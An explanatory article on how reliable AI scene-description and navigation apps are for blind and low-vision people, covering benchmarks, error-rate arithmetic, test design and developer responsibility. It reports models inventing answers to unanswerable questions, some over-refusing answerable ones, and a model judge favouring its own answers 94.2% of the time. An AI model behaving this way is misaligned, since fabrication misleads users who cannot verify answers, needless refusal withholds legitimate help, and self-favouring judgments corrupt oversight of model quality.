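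Google developed the feature with Aira and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers. That is far more people than in any of the studies above, but they were testing the feature during development, and their number doesn't measure how often its answers were right. In an earlier stage of Aira and Google's testing, according to Braille Monitor (2025), testers signed a non-disclosure agreement, a human agent was silently present, and the programme excluded outdoor navigation. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* also describes live professional oversight for the partnership's prototype, which could describe what it saw as the camera moved, but people who download Guided Vision have no human agent silently present.

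Keverenge passes on a warning not to use Guided Vision for navigation or obstacle detection, or in place of a white cane. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this warning on safety grounds. An assistant that sees one frame per second can miss a cyclist, and one whose directions are off by 77 degrees can send someone towards an obstacle.

### When an assistant should speak first

Repeated questions are tiring, and the spice bottle shows that users want an assistant to speak up. The difficulty is that checking every frame creates many chances to be wrong. Suppose an app looks for an umbrella once a second and makes a mistake in only 1% of the frames that don't contain one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a minute is

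$$1-0.99^{60}\approx 0.45$$

The app could wait until it gets the same description from two frames in a row, which would remove most random mistakes and add a second's delay. Waiting wouldn't help with a rolled-up newspaper that looks like a folded umbrella from every angle.

Spoken descriptions can also make it harder to hear other sounds. The woman who walked towards the light was listening for people at the door, and another participant used what he heard to supplement ChatGPT's directions. On a street, blind pedestrians use the sound of traffic to judge where the road is and whether cars are moving. WorldScribe pauses when a conversation starts and raises its volume in noisy places. The pause seems right, but raising the volume beside a busy road seems a mistake because it could drown out the traffic the user needs to hear.

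Rudaz and colleagues raise a different objection. An assistant that speaks without being asked chooses what deserves attention, and a blind listener has fewer ways to dispute the choice. They ask whether it should stay silent about everything except an imminent danger, such as a fast-approaching car. However, latency makes current products least dependable at warning of such dangers.

A better starting point is a suggestion from one of the Michigan participants, who wanted ChatGPT to mention a sign for the stairs if it knew he was looking for them. The user has chosen what the assistant should look for, a false alarm makes him walk a few extra steps, and the assistant can stay quiet the rest of the time. It should also tell him immediately if it can't keep watching the video.

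### People in the background

Ten minutes of live video at one frame per second sends 600 pictures to a company's server, and the user can't see who is in them. OpenAI keeps video clips for 30 days along with the transcript. It doesn't train its models on them unless the user agrees, in which case its staff may also review clips. These controls are reasonable for the account holder, but strangers in the video don't have them and probably don't know they were recorded.

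Live video can capture strangers, but it would be unfair to keep blind people from using it for that reason, because sighted customers see those strangers too. The privacy problem lies mostly in storage, since a sighted customer's glance leaves no recording, and companies could reduce it by deleting the frames when the session ends.

Better memory can conflict with other people's privacy. People wanted ChatGPT to remember where they had already searched, and StateScribe can report changes only because it stores pictures from earlier visits. One participant in its study, a mental health counsellor, suggested that it could describe how a person's clothes differed from last time and whether their expression changed as they talked. A sighted counsellor would notice both without a stored picture of the client. Much of what users asked for doesn't require a record of people. An assistant could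 discard faces before saving anything and still remember the shelves, the signs and the table with the umbrella on it.

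## Deciding whether a tool is fit for a task

One phone can describe a photograph, hold a live conversation about the camera feed, read print aloud, scan a barcode or call a sighted person. The choice between them depends mostly on five questions. The first is how serious an error would be, because that determines how much effort to spend on the other four.

1. What would an error cost? A wrong answer about the colour of a cushion costs almost nothing. If an error could injure someone or lose them a lot of money, the user needs a second source that doesn't depend on the same photograph.
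2. Can another sense check the answer? A hand can confirm a mug in a second, but touch can't confirm a printed date.
3. Does the scene move? If it does, a true description may be false by the time the user hears it.
4. Does the user need the exact text? A description can get the gist of a label right and one digit wrong.
5. Is the content private? If so, software that runs on the phone is better than a server, and so is a person who has agreed to keep things confidential.

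Developers can use the same questions to set an app's defaults, such as running a second query whenever somebody asks about a dose. Evaluators can use them to decide which errors to count separately.

For four common tasks, the answers point to different tools:

| | Choosing a shirt | Reading a medicine dose | Finding an entrance | Crossing a road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still description | Good first choice | Finds the label, unsafe alone for the number | Mentions a door, often with poor directions | Layout only, before crossing |
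| Live video assistant | Handy for comparing several | Helps with aiming, may miss small print | Some help, at a slow walk | Unsafe |
| Text recognition or barcode | Size and washing instructions | Best software option | Signs and door numbers | Street names only |
| Remote sighted assistance | Worth a call before a big occasion | Good, if confidential | Good, but slow | Layout only, before crossing |
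| Cane or guide dog | No use | No use | Essential throughout | Essential, together with hearing |

### Choosing a shirt

Choosing outfits, one of the common uses mentioned in the survey by Karamolegkou and colleagues, is well suited to descriptions of still photographs. The shirt stays still, there is nothing to read, and the photograph reveals little if the rest of the bedroom is out of view. A wrong colour usually causes only a little embarrassment.

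Live video is faster than separate photographs for checking six shirts on a rail, but it also shows the company providing the service more of the bedroom. Before a job interview, it is worth calling a sighted person for an opinion, since whether two pieces of clothing go together is partly a matter of taste. Once the user knows which shirt is which, a safety pin in the collar lets them identify it by touch, without more photographs.

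### Reading a medicine dose

With medication, nearly every answer is different. An error could be serious, and a box of 100 mg tablets can feel the same as a box of 200 mg ones. The tool has to read the dose correctly, and the label may show the patient's name. The task is easy only in that the package stays still.

A description app can help to find the label on a medicine bottle, but it is a poor source for the dose. In the VisionPal diaries, 46% of GPT-4o's answers about text contained something false. Newer models probably do better, but nobody has shown that they are accurate enough to read a dose. Ordinary text recognition is less likely to fill in a smudged line with a plausible phrase, although it can also fail on a curved bottle. A barcode can identify the product and often its strength, but not the dose that a doctor prescribed for this patient, which is on the pharmacy's label.

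A sensible routine is to read the whole medicine label with text recognition and ring the pharmacy if anything is new or surprising. The pharmacist has the prescription on record and doesn't need a photograph. Asking a second model is a weaker check, because two models can make the same mistake. Once the bottle is identified, the user can put a rubber band round it to recognise it by touch next time.

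### Finding a building's entrance

Map apps often leave a blind pedestrian near a building but not at its entrance. *InSight* (2026), which presents a navigation app for people with visual impairments, attributes this to inaccurate positioning and instructions written for sighted users. A wrong answer about where the entrance is usually wastes a few minutes, and the user can correct it with a cane, the sound of a door or a draught of warm air. Directions go out of date each time the user turns.

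A photo description may confirm that there is a glass door without making clear where it is. In *ObjectFinder* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), blind participants said that photo descriptions did not help them work out an object's direction or distance. The paper's system uses smart glasses with a depth sensor. The user names a target, and when the detector finds it, the system gives a position such as "11 o'clock, 2.4 meters away". A language model then describes what is around the target or plans a route to it.

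The eight participants found this less taxing than the comparison system. But the language model's directions in route planning were right only 79.8% of the time. If that rate applied independently to each direction, a route with three directions would be entirely right about half the time. The depth sensor is better for locating the door, and the language model is more useful for describing what is next to it.

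Signs can also carry codes for a phone to read. NaviLens uses coloured codes that resemble QR codes, and a phone can detect the largest from 60 feet away. According to *Commute Booster*, coverage in New York remains limited because somebody has to design and install a code at every door and lift.

A remote sighted assistant can recognise an entrance that no detector has a label for. But Liu and colleagues point out that these assistants spend a lot of time getting the camera into position and find it hard to keep the user oriented. The user still needs a cane or dog for the steps on the way to it.

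### Travel apps that use sensors

Some of the best evidence on walking comes from apps that don't describe scenes. Raymond Liu and Patrick Slade developed one of these, Mobilio, at Harvard. It runs on a phone worn on the chest and combines the camera with GPS, motion sensors and, on phones that have it, LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. A vision model trained on pictures from a pedestrian's viewpoint identifies walkable surfaces. The app then beeps from the left or right to steer the user, and adjusts the beeps to how accurately that person follows them. According to Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, all of this happens on the phone, so the app doesn't have to wait for a server.

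The researchers tested Mobilio with nine blind people and five with a visual impairment. Everyone used a white cane throughout, once with Mobilio and once with Google Maps. Nature Asia's *Engineering* (2026) gives the results:

| Course | Measure | Mobilio compared with Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor path | Time | 13% less |
| Outdoor path | Verbal corrections | About 72% fewer |
| Indoor obstacle course | Contacts with surroundings | 41% fewer |
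| Indoor obstacle course | Time | About 17% more |

The two best-known figures, 13% faster and 41% fewer collisions, come from different courses. On the course with fewer collisions, people were also slower, which seems an acceptable trade-off. The 41% is a reduction in contacts, and a cane works by touching things, so it doesn't necessarily mean 41% fewer injuries.

Google Maps is also a weak baseline, since it doesn't detect obstacles. Harvard SEAS reports a tougher comparison, in which Mobilio was about as reliable as a human guide at getting people to their destination without major errors. But participants still needed more than a quarter as many corrections with Mobilio as with Google Maps, and a user alone on the street has nobody to correct them. The researchers want to test Mobilio in more places and weather conditions and over longer use, and it is not yet a product.

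Another app, UNav, works out the user's position by matching the camera's view with a 3D map. NYU Langone Health reports that UNav beat in-person directions from a trained guide on eight of nine measures, including wrong turns and cane contacts with obstacles. The routes were 50 to 200 metres long, on a university campus in Bangkok that the researchers had mapped in advance. The result is good evidence for a hospital or university willing to make a map, but it is little help to a user in an unmapped building.

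In *Navigating Independence* (2026), only 6 of 32 people who used digital navigation aids considered them sufficient for navigation. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 35%.

Canes have a short range and miss obstacles above the waist, as *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) points out, so a sensor that detects a low branch can give a warning that a cane can't. Researchers quoted by Physician's Weekly found that a collision-warning device reduced collisions, but acknowledged that no electronic aid had replaced the cane or guide dog.

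### Crossing a road

A wrong description could kill a blind person who relies on it to cross a road. Vehicles keep moving while a live assistant processes a frame, so its description could be correct for that frame but out of date by the time the user hears it.

*VIABench* tests models on 761 videos, 530 of them from visually impaired people and the rest staged. Models struggled most with giving unprompted warnings of hazards before the user reached them. One sample question, "What color is the traffic light now?", needs an immediate answer, and even a correct answer of "green" doesn't prove that the cars have stopped.

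A remote assistant understands traffic better than a model does, but sees only a narrow, delayed view of it over a call. Mobilio's vision model can recognise a crossing, which helps a blind pedestrian get to the right place. But to decide whether to step off the kerb, the pedestrian needs the sound of the traffic, an audible or vibrating signal where there is one, and the cane or dog. If the junction is too confusing to judge by ear, the safest help is from someone who is there in person.

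Photographs can still be useful beforehand. A user could ask from the pavement whether there is a post with a button, then find it by hand. If the description is wrong, the user loses half a minute but is still on the pavement.

### Twelve models on five tasks

Most users can't test an app thoroughly, so they depend on published benchmarks. In 2025, Karamolegkou and colleagues built one from a survey of 106 people with visual impairments, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In the survey, 87% said they used or would use AI as a visual assistant, 9% said no and 4% were unsure. The most common complaint was inaccuracy, and people often said they couldn't verify the answers. Opinions on using AI for navigation were spread across the whole rating scale.

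The 87% includes people who only said they would use it. Few participants were blind. Of the 118 people who answered the screening question, before the researchers removed those without an impairment, 4.2% described themselves as legally blind. The survey therefore mostly represents people with low vision, who can check some answers by looking.

The researchers then chose five tasks and tested twelve open models, although not every model could do every task. All scores are out of 100.

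| Task | Version | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs | Ordinary | 70.9–81.0 |
| | Culturally specific | 47.4–76.9 |
| Questions about photographs | English | 40.2–75.6 |
| | 34 other languages | 16.9–44.9 |
| Transcribing braille | English sentences | 2.0–73.8 |
| Naming objects in video | Everyday objects | 52.2–69.8 |
| | Assistive objects | 20.8–44.2 |
| Questions about video | Appearance | 56.0–78.2 |
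| | Position | 46.3–64.1 |
| | Unanswerable | 7.7–17.7 |

The rows use different scales. The score of 81 for descriptions measures how closely they match the photographs and the descriptions people wrote, not the percentage that were right. The braille score measures overlap with the correct text.

Of the eight models tested on braille, only Qwen2-VL could read it to any useful extent, and the other seven scored below 10. This looks like a gap in training that developers could close fairly easily. After the researchers trained Llama 3.2 on braille sentences, its score rose from 8.5 to as high as 86.4, and most of the improvement came in the first 30,000 examples. Questions about whole paragraphs of braille remained difficult.

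The weak results on assistive objects are more concerning, because a visual assistant for blind people should recognise a braille display at least as well as a television remote. Assistive objects are rare in the pictures that models learn from.

The most worrying scores are for questions that couldn't be answered from the video. A model that was asked what was written on a parcel replied "Amazon", though the text wasn't legible in the video. Telling the models to express uncertainty helped only a little, and some then expressed uncertainty about questions they could have answered.

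The benchmark doesn't test navigation or any commercial models, and all twelve models it does test are now old. There seem to be no scores for current commercial models on the same five tasks. On other tests, newer models are better at interpreting images but have improved less at declining to answer when they should. Qwen3-VL, a later open model, still answered most of the unanswerable VizWiz questions when given an ordinary prompt.

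Model size also matters. On the three task groups in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, GPT-5.4 scored 58%, 79% and 78%, while GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller version, scored 27%, 66% and 55%. An app might use the smaller one to save time or money, so a buyer would learn very little from "powered by GPT-5.4" unless the developer gave the exact version.

### Reading an error rate

An error rate for one answer can sound reassuring until the user asks for several. In the VisionPal diaries, 8.2% of first descriptions contained a hallucination. If errors are independent, the chance that ten descriptions contain at least one is

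$$1-(1-0.082)^{10}\approx 0.57$$

or 57%. Someone who takes ten photographs a day should therefore expect a false statement on most days. If the errors cluster, for instance because the lens was dirty all morning, more days will pass without one and the bad days will be worse.

A perfect test result is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose that an app makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

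$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. By the usual statistical convention, the test can't rule out any rate up to about 1%. A handy shortcut for a clean run is to divide 3 by the number of trials. For small tests the exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit, so a user who tries an app on 20 familiar objects and hears no mistakes can rule out only error rates above about 14%.

Even 300 trials would be far too few to test a tool for crossing roads. Suppose a tool wrongly reports that the road is clear once in 1,000 crossings, and its user crosses four roads a day. The user would hear an average of about 1.5 false reports a year, with a 77% chance of hearing at least one. An evaluator would need roughly 3,000 crossings without a mistake to show that the tool's error rate was no higher than one in 1,000.

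An app's overall error rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose two apps describe medicine labels. App A makes a mistake on 8% of labels, but only one in 100 of those mistakes is a wrong dose, and the rest are about things like the colour of the box. App B makes a mistake on 3% of labels, and one in five of those is a wrong dose. App A therefore gives a wrong dose for 0.08% of labels and App B for 0.6%, which makes App B more than seven times as likely to give a wrong dose despite its lower overall error rate.

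A useful estimate of risk is therefore the product of three things: how often an error occurs, how likely the user is to miss it, and how much harm it does. Blind users in one home study missed about half of an app's wrong product names. The chance of missing an error will be close to 100% when the app gives a wrong but plausible dose for a box the user has never held before.

### What a sound test would include

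*Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024), a systematic review of assistive technologies for people with visual impairments, found that most of those with a testable prototype had not been tested in a study with people with sight loss. Many of the papers it reviewed also failed to report what went wrong.

A sound test starts with photographs that blind and low-vision people took for their own reasons, including blurred and badly framed ones. It should include beginners and use photographs that the model wasn't trained on. Twenty people asking 15 questions each don't provide 300 independent trials, because one person's questions and habits tend to be alike, so recruiting more people is better than collecting more questions from each.

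A test should include unanswerable questions as often as people ask them, which was about 12% of the time in the VisionPal diaries. If a model gives false answers to 20% of the answerable questions and makes something up for all the unanswerable ones, its overall error rate is almost 30%. The test also has to count needless refusals, because a model that always declines to answer would get a perfect score on the unanswerable questions.

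Omissions are harder to count because there is nothing in the answer to mark wrong. One way to count them is to have the photographer record what they want to know before hearing a description. A sighted person then lists everything in the picture that bears on it, also before seeing the model's answer. If the user is looking for a way in and the photograph shows a notice reading "Use side door", a description that mentions the brickwork but not the notice has omitted what the user needed. A measure such as CHAIR, which counts only invented objects, would not count this as an error.

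Sighted people need to check the facts, but blind people should judge whether an answer is useful. In their work on PAVE, Li and colleagues give the example of a mug. Someone who wants to pick it up needs to know where it is relative to their body, not only that it is there. The researchers' criteria cover direction, depth, safety, hallucination, sufficiency and conciseness. Evaluators shouldn't know which app produced each answer.

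Using another model to mark the answers can save money, but it can also miss many faults. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted a known fault into a good answer, and each judge had to identify the fault from a list of 12 types. The best judge, GPT-5.4, was right 52.6% of the time, even though it could name two types for each answer. Omitted evidence was among the hardest faults to spot.

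When GPT-5.4 compared its own answers with the reference answers, it chose its own 94.2% of the time. Some of them may have been better, but a company shouldn't use GPT-5.4 to decide whether GPT-5.4 is good enough. Several of the smaller models used as judges tended to choose longer answers, which is a drawback when judging spoken descriptions. Models could still help sort thousands of answers for human review.

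A test of live video has to run at the real product's speed, including network delays, and count false alarms and missed events separately. VIABench also tests whether a model warns the user when the picture has become unreliable, for example because something is covering the camera. Published results for any product should give the exact model, prompt and date, and report dangerous errors separately from trivial ones. The developer should repeat the test when it replaces the model, since users may not notice the change.

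### Disclaimers and responsibility

Makers' warnings are broad, and those for Apple's descriptions, Guided Vision and ChatGPT's live video all rule out navigation. Makers mostly promote the tools with harmless examples, such as a guitar or a dropped earbud. But Guided Vision's suggested uses also include reading tiny labels, many of which are on medicine.

People don't always use these tools as the warnings advise. They use Be My AI to find objects although its terms say it isn't a mobility aid, and blind users of ChatGPT may never have heard its warning because screen readers couldn't read it. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, about one in five users of AI descriptions reported a mistake that had hurt them.

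Companies have a reasonable case for leaving some of the responsibility with users. They can't know what someone will do with an answer, or whether that person can easily call a pharmacist. Blind adults are entitled to take risks, and some have said they would rather have doubtful information than none. If developers had to pay for every misread label, the easiest response would be to stop their tools from reading labels. Blind people have already lost useful answers because of cautious rules about faces and letters.

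Users can't weigh a risk if nobody has told them how large it is. The developer chooses the model and the prompt, decides when the app declines to answer, and can test thousands of photographs, while a user can test perhaps 20. A general warning shifts the risk to users without giving them any of the developer's knowledge. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) describes a review that found that the major commercial systems lack alerts that put hazards first and don't indicate how reliable each answer is.

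The fairest way to divide responsibility for harm is by who could have prevented it. A company that suggests using its app to read small labels should test the app on that task, publish how often it gets the numbers wrong, and answer for the failures. It should also make its warnings audible and have them name the task, as in "Don't use this to decide when to cross". A user who hears that warning and still relies on the app to cross bears much more of the responsibility than someone who trusts a misread dose from a product advertised for labels, even if a sentence in that product's terms of service said not to.
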